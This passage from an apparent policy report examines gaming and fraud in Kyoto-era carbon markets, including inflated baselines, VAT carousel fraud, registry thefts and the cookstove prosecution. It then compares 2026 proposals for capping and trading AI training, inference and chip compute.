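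Some baselines were recognisably implausible even without a detailed study of the projects. About a quarter of all JI credits came from 78 Ukrainian projects at heaps of mining waste, which can catch fire because they contain leftover coal. Developers extracted the coal or put out the fires, and claimed credits for the emissions this prevented. Together, the claims implied that the projects had produced about 30 per cent of Ukraine's coal. Almost all the projects registered in 2012, at least four years after work had begun.

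The claimed savings from projects to repair and extend Ukraine's gas distribution network came to 14.3 million tonnes a year. The country reported annual emissions of only 10.5 million tonnes from gas distribution, so the claims implied that these emissions would have more than doubled without JI. Rising gas prices had also given the companies their own reason to repair leaks.

A government with a surplus lost nothing by issuing bad credits, but governments with surpluses still differed in how many they issued. An official at Ukraine's JI agency told Kollmuss and colleagues that it "did not make a big issue of additionality". Poland also had a surplus, but 70 per cent of its credits came from project types that Kollmuss and colleagues rated highly. The figure was 97 per cent for Germany, which had no large surplus and so had good reason to be careful.

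### When climate policy changes the baseline

A country can lose credits by passing a law that requires emissions cuts. If a government requires factories to destroy HFC-23, the destruction becomes part of the baseline because it would happen without the CDM, and the factories earn no credits for it.

China taxed the revenue from HFC-23 credits at 65 per cent. Wara reported that the tax had raised more than 2 billion dollars by 2008, and regarded this as what critics of the CDM had predicted. The tax still left a factory with about 1.14 euros of profit per kilogram of refrigerant when credits sold for 10 euros. Munnings and colleagues found no evidence that China or Mexico required factories to destroy HFC-23 between 2006 and 2013. That fits the theory that credits delay regulation, but both countries may have had no plans for such a law anyway.

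The Executive Board tried to remove this incentive with a rule about national policies, which it clarified in 2005. Developers could leave out of the baseline any policy favouring cleaner technology that a government had adopted after 11 November 2001, around the time states agreed the CDM's detailed rules. A country could then subsidise wind power without losing credits. The Board also told developers to ignore policies favouring dirtier technology if they dated from after 11 December 1997, when states adopted Kyoto, so that a government could not raise baselines by subsidising coal. But the rule did not remove the incentive for HFC-23 projects, because under their method credits were still available only for destruction beyond what the law required.

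The rule avoided discouraging good policies, but it allowed some projects that were not additional to earn credits. The wind farm in the earlier example earned 11 million dollars a year, a return of 9.1 per cent against a benchmark of 10 per cent. Suppose a new subsidy adds 2 million dollars a year, raising the return to about 11.5 per cent. Investors will now build the farm without credits. But the rule lets the developer leave out the subsidy and report a return of 9.1 per cent, so the farm still qualifies. If the Board counted the subsidy, the farm would fail the test, and the government would have had less reason to introduce the subsidy.

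It is even harder to say what would have happened without credits when the state runs the whole industry. Wara found that 24 Chinese gas-fired power stations, with a combined capacity of 17.6 gigawatts, had applied to the CDM by the end of 2007. That compared with 18.4 gigawatts for all the gas plants China planned to build between 2004 and 2009. Each applicant argued that coal was cheaper and that its plant therefore needed credits. But the government wanted more gas power to reduce air pollution and make energy supplies more secure, and had backed a pipeline with contracts that committed the new plants to pay for gas. The additionality test treated each plant as a private investment in a competitive market, so the Board had no way to take the national plan into account.

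In 2009 the Board examined the prices, or tariffs, that Chinese authorities set for wind power. Some new wind farms had received lower tariffs than earlier farms, and Board members suspected that the authorities had cut the tariffs to make the new farms appear to need credits. In December the Board rejected ten Chinese wind projects. Chinese officials denied that the CDM had influenced the tariffs.

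The same wind farm illustrates the suspected incentive. At a high tariff it earns 12.1 million dollars a year, a return of 10.4 per cent, and does not qualify for credits. If the authorities cut the tariff so that it earns 11 million, it qualifies and receives another 1.5 million from foreign buyers. The developer then earns 12.5 million in total, and the electricity company saves 1.1 million. Both gain at the foreign buyers' expense. But authorities may also lower tariffs because turbines have become cheaper, and the Board could not observe their motives. It began to test Chinese projects against the highest tariff that comparable farms had received. This removed the reward for a strategic cut, but also made it harder for farms to qualify if their tariffs were lower for ordinary reasons.

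### How well the remedies worked

Limits based on past output reduced the damage at the HFC-23 factories but did not end the gaming. *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, a published comment on Schneider's article, concluded from his evidence that the safeguards had been unsuccessful. The Russian factories show how much worse the results could be without such limits. Russia's own safeguard barred a project from receiving more credits than it had requested in its bid, but the gas projects still changed their plans and earned far more than they had originally forecast.

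Benchmarks have a better record. A benchmark credits every factory against the same emission rate, so a factory can't raise its baseline by producing more waste per tonne of product. Schneider proposed an ambitious benchmark for HFC-23, and the Board's revised method cut the maximum waste ratio from 3 per cent to 1 per cent. At the 10,000-tonne factory in the example, this would reduce the limit from 3.51 million credits to 1.17 million. Those credits would still be worth about 40 times the cost of destroying the credited gas. But the change came too late to affect most factories.

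JI projects at nitric acid plants provide a better test. Most Western European governments credited only reductions below a benchmark of 1.4 to 2.5 kilograms of nitrous oxide per tonne of acid, while Eastern European states and Sweden used looser benchmarks of 4.3 to 13.5 kilograms. Kollmuss and colleagues considered overcrediting unlikely and rated this the only one of the six largest project types with high overall quality. Benchmarks suit nitric acid because every plant makes the same product and the European Union had already studied what good equipment could achieve. A single emission rate would be much harder to set for projects as varied as steelworks and heating networks.

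Parties to the Kyoto Protocol discussed discounting credits but never applied a general discount to the CDM. A modest discount would not have stopped the gaming at HFC-23 factories. At 10 euros per credit, destroying a tonne of HFC-23 earned 117,000 euros and cost about 2,950. Half as many credits would still have brought in 58,500 euros. To bring revenue down to cost, the Board would have had to issue about one credit for every 40 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, and a wind farm credited at that rate would have earned almost nothing from its credits. Wara preferred to stop crediting such cases and have rich states pay the actual cost through a fund, as they did under the Montreal Protocol.

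The 2012 Doha climate conference let governments carry surplus allowances (AAUs) into Kyoto's second period but restricted their use. A state without a target for that period, such as Russia, could not sell its surplus to states with one. The conference also decided to cancel any second-period AAUs above a state's average emissions in 2008 to 2010. This affected Ukraine most, because its proposed target was 76 per cent of 1990 emissions while its actual emissions were about 42 per cent.

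These rules kept most of the old surplus out of later accounts, but they did not affect the JI credits that states had already issued. Russia issued 210 million of its 266 million credits in 2012, and Ukraine issued more than five times as many that year as in 2011, although prices had collapsed. Kollmuss and colleagues also warned that draft reforms of JI would let existing projects keep earning credits without a new additionality test. They recommended limiting further credits to projects that would otherwise shut down.

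## What kinds of fraud occurred, and which safeguards worked?

The costliest fraud in the carbon markets was tax evasion, which didn't require false emissions data. Criminals also broke into companies' accounts, and a government resold credits that companies had already used to cover their emissions. These frauds hurt taxpayers and traders. Project developers who falsified their data did a different kind of harm, because they obtained credits for reductions that never took place. The inflated baselines at the gas factories were mostly not fraud, since the rules allowed them.

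### Tax fraud with European allowances

Companies in the European Union add value-added tax (VAT) to their prices and pass it on to the government, after deducting the VAT they paid to their own suppliers. A company that sells to a business in another member country charges no VAT. International Business Times' *Carbon fraud causes 5 billion euro tax loss* describes how fraudsters used this gap. Suppose VAT is 20 per cent and an allowance costs 12.50 euros:

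1. A company buys 100,000 allowances from abroad for 1.25 million euros and pays no VAT.
2. It sells them to a second company in its own country for the same price plus 250,000 euros of VAT.
3. Its owners disappear with the 250,000 euros.
4. The second company sells the allowances abroad, again without VAT, and reclaims the 250,000 euros it paid.

The government has refunded 250,000 euros that it never received, and the group can bring the same allowances back and repeat the fraud. Criminals had earlier run this "carousel" with goods such as mobile phones, but they had to prove that those goods had crossed a border. Allowances only had to move between electronic accounts. A spokesman for Europol, the European police agency, called allowances "an incredibly lucrative target for criminals", according to Green Left's *Europe* (2010).

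Trading on several exchanges began to rise suspiciously in late 2008 and peaked in May 2009. Europol's *Carbon Credit Watch* (2009), a press release of 9 December, estimated that governments had lost about 5 billion euros over 18 months and that fraud made up as much as 90 per cent of trading in some countries.

The research firm New Energy Finance thought the estimated loss of 5 billion euros was too high. *How Bad is Climate Trading Fraud?* (2010), a news review by the Chinese research centre CEEP, gives the arithmetic. At an average price of 15.80 euros and VAT of 17 per cent, each allowance carried about 2.70 euros of tax, so a loss that large would require fraudulent trades in 1.9 billion allowances, or 27 per cent of the whole market. New Energy Finance estimated 400 million allowances for 2009, about 7 per cent, which would mean a loss of about 1.1 billion euros. That looks too low,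 because France's national audit court later put the loss in France alone at 1.6 billion.

EUbusiness' *Tax fraud loses EU carbon trading billions* reported that France, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and Spain had changed their tax rules by December 2009. France stopped charging VAT on allowances. The Netherlands made the buyer pay the tax directly to the government, so the seller never had the money to steal. Europol reported that trading in the four countries then fell by up to 90 per cent. Honest companies could reclaim the tax anyway, so they had little reason to trade less, and most of the lost trade was probably fraudulent.

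But the fraud moved to countries that had kept the old rules. Italy's power exchange halted carbon trading in late 2010, and on 17 December police raided about 150 Italian companies, according to Eurasia Review's *EU Losses 5 Bln Euros Due To VAT-Fraud In Carbon Credits*. Police across Europe arrested more than 100 people that year. The European Union allowed all member states to make the buyer pay the tax but did not require it. In 2015, EUobserver reported that the European Court of Auditors had found that the market "remains at risk to VAT fraud".

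Courts took years to deal with the cases. In 2012 a London court sentenced the leader of one group to 15 years in prison. In 2016 a Paris court sentenced two organisers to eight years each for a fraud worth 283 million euros. The same year, a Frankfurt court sentenced a former Deutsche Bank employee to three years in prison and gave several of his colleagues suspended sentences.

### Stolen allowances

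Each European country originally ran its own registry, an online system of accounts much like a bank's, and some protected accounts with little more than a password. In January 2010 criminals sent companies emails that appeared to come from the registries and asked them to log in on a fake website. The criminals used the stolen passwords to move about 250,000 allowances out of German accounts, then quickly sold them. Several countries closed their registries for days. That November thieves took 1.6 million allowances from the Romanian branch of Holcim, a cement company.

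The largest disruption came on 19 January 2011, when the European Commission stopped transfers in every national registry after thefts in Austria, the Czech Republic and elsewhere. The first registries reopened after about two weeks and the last in April. Thieves had taken roughly 2 million allowances, about 0.1 per cent of a year's supply. Even this small amount caused a lot of trouble, because any allowance on sale might be stolen and national laws differed on whether an innocent buyer could keep it. In 2012 an English court ordered a trading firm to compensate a German company for 21,000 stolen allowances that the firm had bought.

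The EU moved all the accounts into a single registry in 2012. Under the new rules, a second person had to approve most transfers, many transfers took effect only after a delay of about a day, and buyers could keep stolen allowances they had bought in good faith. No theft on the earlier scale has become public since, although allowances are now worth several times as much. The Commission introduced these protections at about the same time, so it is hard to say which mattered most.

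### Hungary's used credits

In 2010 Hungary sold credits that its companies had already surrendered. A Hungarian power station could meet its obligation under the EU Emissions Trading System by handing in a CER for each tonne of emissions. Hungary then had to retire one unit for the same tonne under Kyoto, but it could choose which kind. Climate Action Network's *Banking of AAU Surpluses Considered Harmful* (2010) explains that Hungary retired a surplus AAU and kept the CER to sell, which Kyoto's rules allowed. Selling the CER was also more attractive than selling the AAU, because CERs fetched a slightly higher price and came with fewer conditions on how the government spent the money.

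A Hungarian official said the country had sold 1.7 million of these CERs for 9 to 9.50 euros each, or about 16 million euros, according to *CO2 Market Rift Over Hungary May Shrink Trading, Investors Say* (2010). Ordinary CERs cost 11.76 euros on BlueNext, an exchange in Paris, so anyone who passed off a used credit as new could gain more than 2 euros per credit. REKK's *The Recycled CER Cabaret* notes that Hungary had made its buyer promise to keep the credits out of the European market. But *Japanese firms eye Hungarys CO credits* (2010) reports that the buyer, a Hungarian company, resold them to a London firm, and that 7,000 soon appeared on BlueNext. European companies could not use them to cover emissions a second time. BlueNext suspended trading in CERs for three days.

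Under Kyoto accounting, nobody had used a unit twice, because an AAU covered the tonne emitted in Hungary and the CER could still cover a tonne elsewhere. The effect on world emissions was the same as if Hungary had sold a surplus AAU. But if a company had managed to surrender the CER in Europe again, one credit would have covered two tonnes under the European cap.

The European Union changed its registry rules to keep used credits from re-entering its market. ENN reported that governments still held about 100 million used credits, which they could in theory sell elsewhere, and that Japan would not stop its companies from buying them. The rule change protected the European market, which Hungary's contract had failed to do, but it did not close the gap in Kyoto's rules that allowed sales elsewhere.

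### Auditors who depended on developers

CDM auditors were supposed to catch false claims about emissions, but they depended for business on the developers who chose and paid them. The Executive Board's main sanction was to suspend an auditing firm's accreditation, which it did to three of the largest firms between 2008 and 2010.

The Board suspended Det Norske Veritas, the auditor of La Esperanza, in November 2008 after an inspection found faults in its internal reviews and in how it assigned qualified staff. The Board suspended SGS in September 2009 for similar reasons. In March 2010 it partly suspended a Korean auditor and fully suspended TÜV SÜD, which the Board believed had endorsed projects despite unresolved doubts about their additionality. Det Norske Veritas and SGS resumed work after about three months.

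These decisions show that the Board was willing to punish even firms it relied on heavily, but because it was mainly judging procedures, they don't show how many bad credits the auditors had let through. The rules also required an auditor whose serious errors had led to excess credits to buy and cancel an equal number of units. Using this power would have given auditors a direct financial reason to be strict, but the Board does not appear to have ever done so.

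There is good evidence that the way auditors are paid affects what they report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested this with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants normally hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors themselves, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the plants they audited then cut pollution.

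The same reform would have made it harder for CDM developers to misreport what they measured, such as a dam's output, but it would have helped less with additionality, which no auditor could measure.

### The cookstove prosecution

The best-documented recent case of alleged data fraud comes from the voluntary market, where private organisations issue the credits. CQC, an American company, gave efficient stoves to households in Africa and Asia. It surveyed some of these households to find out how much fuel they saved and how many stoves still worked. Verra, a standards body, issued credits based on the results.

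On 2 October 2024, federal prosecutors in New York announced fraud charges against Kenneth Newcombe, CQC's former chief executive, and Tridip Goswami, who had run its carbon accounting. Their press release, *U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges In Multi-Year Fraud Scheme*, alleges that in August 2021, surveys in Malawi and Zambia showed about half the expected emission reductions. According to prosecutors, Newcombe called this "a disaster for us", and the managers agreed to alter the results and have an outsider fill in false survey forms. Prosecutors also allege that employees repaired or rebuilt broken and missing stoves in the survey samples, then reported them as working.

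The second method is effective because each stove in a sample represents many others. Suppose a project has 100,000 stoves, and 60 of the 100 that surveyors plan to visit work. The project should earn credits for 60,000 stoves. If employees repair 30 of the broken ones before the visit, it earns credits for 90,000.

Prosecutors say CQC obtained millions of extra credits, worth tens of millions of dollars, and that the false figures also helped it attract an investor. Verra's checks do not seem to have exposed the scheme. Channel 4 News (2024) had found stoves broken or out of use in a village in Malawi, but Newcombe disputed this. He resigned in early 2024, and that June the company announced that its new managers had found wrongdoing and reported it. Prosecutors decided not to charge CQC because it had come forward and agreed to cancel as many credits as it had wrongly obtained. Verra cancelled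 five million, according to Keating's *Verra cancels five million 'overissued' cookstove credits listed by C-Quest Capital*.

Jason Steele, the former chief operating officer, has pleaded guilty and is cooperating with prosecutors. The charges against the other two remain allegations. A judge delayed their trial in December 2024 because Newcombe was having cancer treatment, as Carbon Pulse's *Poor health of former CQC executive Newcombe delays US fraud trial* (2024) reported. In August 2025 the judge declined a government request to speed up the case, according to Quantum Commodity Intelligence's *Judge declines US govt. request to speed up C-Quest case* (2025). A year later the Climate Litigation Database's *United States v. Newcombe* still listed nothing after the indictment.

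### States that sell too much

A government can also sell allowances it will need later. Kyoto held the seller liable, so the buyer could use the units even if the seller missed its target. The alternative, buyer liability, would have cancelled some of the units an overselling state had sold. Buyers would have had to judge each government's reliability, and units from risky states would have sold at a discount. Seller liability kept all AAUs interchangeable and made trading simpler, but it gave buyers no reason to care whether the seller would comply.

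Kyoto's reserve requirement, formally the commitment period reserve, limited how much a state could oversell. The reserve was the lower of two figures:

$$\text{reserve} = \min(0.9 \times \text{assigned amount},\; 5 \times \text{latest reviewed annual emissions})$$

The table applies this to two states with an assigned amount of 460 million tonnes over five years, measured in millions of units.

| | Emits 100 a year | Emits 60 a year |
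|---|---|---|
| Units needed for five years | 500 | 300 |
| 90 per cent of assigned amount | 414 | 414 |
| Five times annual emissions | 500 | 300 |
| Reserve | 414 | 300 |
| Most it can sell | 46 | 160 |
| Shortage after selling that much | 86 | 0 |

The formula let a state with a surplus sell all of it. A state heading for a shortage could still sell a tenth of its allowances, which in this case would raise the shortage from 40 million units to 86 million.

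A state that missed its target owed 1.3 tonnes in the next period for every tonne it emitted over the target, and could not sell allowances until it was back in good standing. Neither penalty mattered to a state that did not plan to have another target. Any state could also withdraw with a year's notice. The first state in the table could sell 46 million units and then withdraw. The buyers could still emit 46 million tonnes more, and no one would have to make up for it.

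No state did this. Canada had not sold its allowances before it left, and most of the states that stayed had units to spare, so the reserve was never seriously tested. Kyoto's compliance committee temporarily suspended Bulgaria, Romania and Ukraine from trading because of faults in their emissions records, and restored their rights once they had corrected the faults. The suspensions worked on these governments, which wanted to keep selling.

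### What the transaction log could check

From 2007 the UNFCCC secretariat ran the international transaction log, a central computer system that checked every transfer between Kyoto registries. It confirmed that the units existed, that the sender held them, that nobody had already retired or cancelled them, and that the sale would not take a state below its reserve. The log blocked any transfer that failed a check. No state is publicly known to have used a forged Kyoto unit or retired the same unit twice.

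The log could not have stopped the other crimes, because each involved valid transfers. The tax fraudsters owned the allowances they traded. Thieves with a stolen password gave orders that looked the same as the owner's. Hungary had never retired its CERs under Kyoto. Tax offices and the European registry had to deal with these problems separately.

A registry also records who holds a credit but doesn't measure the reduction behind it. CQC's credits had valid serial numbers until Verra cancelled them. Even with honest surveys, they might not have represented real reductions, given what Probst and colleagues found about other cookstove projects. Under the CDM, a non-additional wind farm could report its output accurately, pass its audit and receive correctly registered CERs that represented no reduction. A registry of compute allowances would likewise depend on separate measurements of what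 developers' chips had done.

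## What forms of tradable compute quota have been proposed?

Three proposals from 2026 would cap some form of compute and let companies trade allowances. None directly copies the Kyoto Protocol, because none would give states quotas of training compute that they could sell to one another.

The proposal closest to emissions trading is in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, a February 2026 article by Joel Christoph, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School. He would cap the compute used for the riskiest training runs and auction allowances, which he calls permits, to developers. Bornstein and Bedi, in a January 2026 paper revised in May, would cap inference (running models after training) but not training. In July 2026, a group of forecasters called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a scenario that recommends a policy called Plan A. Plan A would cap the production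 of AI chips and robots, counting chips in units of one H100, an Nvidia processor that many developers have used for training.

| | Christoph | Bornstein and Bedi | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Training compute, multiplied by a risk weight | Electric power used for inference | Chips and robots |
| Cap | A total for high-stakes training runs, with no figure | A yearly limit for each company | Production may grow fourfold a year |
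| Holder | Developers | Companies above a set level of compute | Companies in the countries that join |
| Allocation | Auction | Free, by formula | Sale |
| Transfer | Trade | Trade and banking | Trade |
| Penalty | Random audits and rising penalties | Heavy fines and taxes, with no amounts | Each side can destroy the other's chips if the deal collapses |

### Training allowances weighted by risk

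In Christoph's scheme, a regulator decides which training runs are high-stakes, using compute thresholds and other signs of capability, and sets a total for those runs over some period. Independent evaluators then give each developer a multiplier $m$, which is lower for developers with better safeguards and less risk of misuse. A developer needs

$$\text{allowances} = m \times \text{training compute}.$$

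Suppose an allowance for $10^{24}$ FLOP costs 100,000 dollars and two developers each plan a run of $2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. The developer with a multiplier of 0.5 pays 10 million dollars, and the one with a multiplier of 1.5 pays 30 million. The second developer would therefore save money by spending less than 20 million dollars on safeguards that lowered its multiplier to 0.5.

The multiplier also means the cap no longer fixes the amount of training. If the regulator issues allowances for $10^{27}$ FLOP and every developer has a multiplier of 0.5, they can train with $2 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP in total. At 1.5, they can use only about $6.7 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. A lenient evaluator thus increases total training even though every allowance is valid and correctly recorded. Christoph prefers to regulate compute because it is a physical quantity, while judging a model's capabilities is subjective.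 But the multiplier brings back much of that subjective judgement. CDM auditors had similar discretion in judging additionality.

The regulator would enforce the cap through random audits, with penalties high enough to make cheating more expensive than complying. If a developer saves 20 million dollars by hiding a run and inspectors catch one hidden run in ten, the penalty has to exceed 200 million dollars. Auction revenue would pay for audits and evaluations in countries that lack them, which would give countries without frontier developers a reason to take part.

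Christoph concedes several limits. He writes that "compute is not harm" and treats allowances as one layer of regulation among others. High-stakes runs would be hard to define, and developers might split their work into pieces below the threshold. Governments might use the monitoring to spy on private research. In carbon markets, regulators issued too many allowances and accepted doubtful offsets, and these mistakes took years to correct.

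He still concludes that imperfect pricing works better than no pricing. That is plausible for the European cap, which regulators later tightened, but the CDM's non-additional credits are a counterexample.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) raises a more basic objection. It argues that compute is even further removed from risk than a model's capabilities are, so regulators should use it to pick out models for closer examination, not to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. Christoph's method of selecting high-stakes runs fits this advice, but the cap does not, because a developer that cannot afford enough allowances cannot train its model even if evaluators consider it safe.

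### A cap on running models

Bornstein and Bedi want companies to compete on efficiency instead of size, which they expect to reduce emissions and help universities and small companies. Preventing dangerous models is not their aim. They leave training out because they fear that a cap on all AI compute would be unrealistic and would hold back research. Companies would get their allowances free, since otherwise they might move abroad to avoid paying. A company's allocation is

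$$A = O \times B \times C,$$

where $O$ is its recent output in FLOP, $B$ is a benchmark for energy use per FLOP, and $C$ is an assistance factor that the regulator sets for each company. A company that uses less energy per FLOP than the benchmark has allowances left over to sell.

To predict the effect, they model a company that chooses how many FLOP, $x$, to use. More compute improves the company's models, but with diminishing returns, so the cost of their remaining errors is $x^{-k}$. Each FLOP costs $a$ for electricity and equipment. The company minimises $x^{-k} + ax$, which gives

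$$x = \left(\frac{k}{a}\right)^{1/(k+1)}.$$

With trading, each FLOP that the company uses is also one it cannot sell at the market price $b$. The true cost of a FLOP rises to $a + b$, and the company chooses

$$x = \left(\frac{k}{a+b}\right)^{1/(k+1)}.$$

If $k = 1$ and $a = b = 0.01$, compute use falls from 10 units to 7.07, or by 29 per cent.

The algebra is correct, but it describes a tax more than a cap. The company's allocation does not appear in the second formula, so the company would cut to 7.07 units whether it received allowances for 5 units or for 50. A tax of $b$ per FLOP would have the same effect. The model fixes the price, whereas in a real market the price depends on how many allowances the regulator issues. Suppose all companies are identical and each gets allowances for 10 units. At a price of 0.01, each would like to use 7.07 and sell 2.93, but nobody wants to buy, so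 the price falls to zero and they all use 10. To bring them down to 7.07, the regulator would have to issue allowances for only 7.07 units each.

The allocation rule makes that difficult because allowances grow with output. A company that exactly meets the benchmark and has an assistance factor of 1 gets enough allowances to match its past use, so its allowances double once its use has doubled. Bornstein and Bedi expect the benchmark to fall as companies become more efficient, and expect this to reduce total compute. But if new chips need 20 per cent less energy per FLOP, the company needs 20 per cent fewer allowances for the same work, so it can still do as much as before if the benchmark falls by 20 per cent.

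The rule also changes the incentive in their model. Let $r$ be the number of FLOP for which a company gains allowances later when it uses one more FLOP now. The cost of a FLOP is then $a + b(1-r)$ instead of $a + b$. With the same numbers as before, and ignoring the delay before the new allowances arrive:

| Allowances gained per FLOP used ($r$) | Compute used |
|---|---|
| 0, as in the published model | 7.07 |
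| 0.9 | 9.53 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 1.2 | 11.18 |

A company reaches the last row if it uses about a sixth less energy per FLOP than the benchmark allows, and it would then use more compute than without the scheme. The rule could still reduce the energy used per calculation, but it works more like baseline-and-credit than cap-and-trade. To limit the total, the regulator would have to scale back every company's allocation to fit a fixed cap, as the EU Emissions Trading System does with its free allowances.

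### Plan A and the production of chips

Plan A begins with an agreement between the United States and China. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote small parts of the scenario, describes the two governments taking joint control of new chips, tracking down existing ones and moving them to data centres that both can inspect. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The governments then set a ceiling on how capable AI models may be and raise it together, until they pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts.

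The plan applies cap-and-trade to the production of robots and compute. According to a passage quoted in *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong, countries in the agreement limit this production to fourfold growth a year, and in 2032 the United States has a cap of 80 million robots and the equivalent of 5 billion H100s. By then a permit for one robot costs about 200,000 dollars. In their summary of an interview about the plan, Rodriguez and Cox describe the limit as one doubling a year, but they may mean growth of the whole economy rather than of hardware.

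The proceeds go to the public as a dividend. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) include state-issued permits for compute and robots in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, a survey of policies for sharing the income from AI. They argue that a policy is most likely to reduce inequality lastingly if it spreads the income from such hardware widely, for example through a basic income financed by capital taxes. If companies paid 200,000 dollars for each of Plan A's 80 million American robots, the government would raise 16 trillion dollars, or about 47,000 dollars for every American. That is close to the 45,000-dollar dividend that *Plan A by AI 2040* reports for 2032.

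The production cap is partly meant to preserve the balance of power. If the American economy grew by 150 per cent a year and the Chinese by 100 per cent, the ratio of American to Chinese output would rise about ninefold in ten years, and China might break the agreement before then. Plan A has a separate ceiling on capability, meant to prevent dangerous models. Trade affects only who gets the hardware, and companies cannot buy permission to exceed the ceiling.

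The plan might also extend cap-and-trade to consumer chips, such as those in gaming computers. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, this would become necessary if production seemed likely to roughly double, because someone could then gather enough of these chips to train a dangerous model without being noticed. Manufacturers could avoid the cap by redesigning their chips to be useless for AI training.

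The LessWrong review predicts that the national caps will be the hardest part to negotiate and finds no obvious way to divide them between China and the United States. A per-person limit would reduce China's lead in robots, while the United States would object to caps based on what each country already has. Kyoto's negotiators took the second approach, which left Russia with its large surplus.

Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that Plan A mainly makes each country's activities visible to the others. In one scene, governments ban a training practice when a majority, weighted by bargaining power, considers it unsafe. On this reading, the agreement contains few fixed limits, and strong states can keep renegotiating the rest. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement would rather heavily restrict the supply of compute and let research on algorithms continue,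 gaining perhaps 15 to 30 years.

### Limits without trade

Most proposals for an international limit on AI training include no trading. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that expects superhuman AI to cause human extinction if developers build it with current methods, published one such proposal in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) is a draft treaty that would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. A thousand H100s, each sustaining $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second, would reach the $10^{24}$ limit in about a month. Some existing models already exceed it, including DeepSeek-R1 at roughly $4 \times 10^{24}$.

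The United States and China would lead the agreement, and members would pressure others through export controls, sanctions and visa bans. If that failed, they would disrupt the offending project. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments currently lack the political will for this.

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a shorter treaty in 2023. It also starts with a ban on training above $10^{24}$ FLOP, and it requires states to regulate training above $10^{21}$. Members would review the ban every year, because better methods will let developers build dangerous models with less compute. The draft sets no specific penalty for breaking the treaty. A state could leave six months after giving notice, compared with a year under Kyoto.

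Both treaties limit the size of each run, not the total amount of training, so there is no quota to divide up. A state could permit a hundred runs of $9 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP without breaking the ban. Trading would also defeat the treaties' purpose, because a developer entitled to $10^{24}$ FLOP could buy another developer's equal share and train a model with $2 \times 10^{24}$. A treaty could avoid this by limiting the size of every run and letting developers trade shares of a fixed total of compute for runs below that limit.

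There is little agreement on how high the limit should be. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, only four of which give a figure. Their bans start at $10^{24}$, $10^{25}$ and, in two cases, $10^{27}$ FLOP, a thousandfold range. The two $10^{27}$ proposals, by Miotti and by Anthony Aguirre, also limit processing speed, to $10^{19}$ and $10^{20}$ operations a second. A single run would take more than three years to reach $10^{27}$ FLOP at Miotti's speed limit and about four months at Aguirre's.

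A fixed compute limit becomes looser as algorithms improve. If researchers find a way to train an equally capable model with half the compute, a limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP allows a model that used to need $2 \times 10^{24}$. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict some AI research as well. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, adopts the same combination of compute thresholds, chip monitoring and research restrictions. A tradable quota would loosen in the same way unless governments kept reducing the total.

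*How to pace the US frontier*, published by the AI Futures Project in August 2026, suggests a domestic alternative. American developers could have to use at least 70 per cent of their compute to serve outside customers and 25 per cent for safety research that they publish, which would leave at most 5 per cent for making models more capable. A percentage does not cap the total either. A company with a million chips could use 50,000 for this work, or 100,000 if it bought another million. The project would measure the models' capabilities and adjust the percentages if progress was too fast. It also proposes a maximum level of risk for each company, such as a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe per month, as estimated by outside assessors.

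### Compute taxes and ordinary compute markets

The AI Futures Project lists taxes and subsidies as another way to slow AI development, though not among its main recommendations. Growiec and colleagues also review taxes on compute, robots and tokens. One earlier scheme would charge developers a fee for each training run. The fee would depend on the number of parameters and the amount and type of data, so that developers of small specialised models would pay almost nothing. Critics replied that developers could rent servers in a country without the fee, or train parts of a large model separately and combine them. A national cap on training would have the same two weaknesses.

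Companies already trade compute itself, but this has a different purpose from trading rights under a cap. Salmon (2025) argues in *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute* that compute should become a commodity like oil, because that would attract investment. Such a market would probably increase the supply of compute.

*Quota Marketplace* (2026) describes an internal market in which Google uses prices to allocate several hundred thousand AI chips among its teams for training. This is good evidence that an organisation can price and reallocate large amounts of training compute. But Google owns all the chips, and its teams can't leave the market or hide a data centre. The total quota is the number of chips Google has made available, and Google can raise it by buying more.

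### National caps on chips, and where governments stand

The US Commerce Department's AI diffusion rule, an export rule issued in January 2025, came closest to setting national compute quotas. It divided countries into three groups. Eighteen close partners could buy advanced AI chips without a national limit, while China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes could buy almost none. Most other countries could each import chips with the combined computing power of about 50,000 H100s between 2025 and 2027. A government could double its cap by signing an agreement with the United States, and small orders did not count towards the cap. Approved companies could build larger data centres under separate limits.

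If 50,000 H100s only trained models, at the speed assumed above, they would perform about $6 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP a year and reach the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues in 14 hours. The rule did not cap world compute, because Nvidia could sell the chips it withheld from one country to buyers in the United States. Countries could not trade their caps, so one that wanted only 20,000 chips could not sell the rest of its entitlement to a neighbour.

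The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to start complying. It argued that the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with the countries in the middle group. Unlike the states that negotiated their targets under Kyoto, those countries had not negotiated their caps. They also received nothing in return for staying within them.

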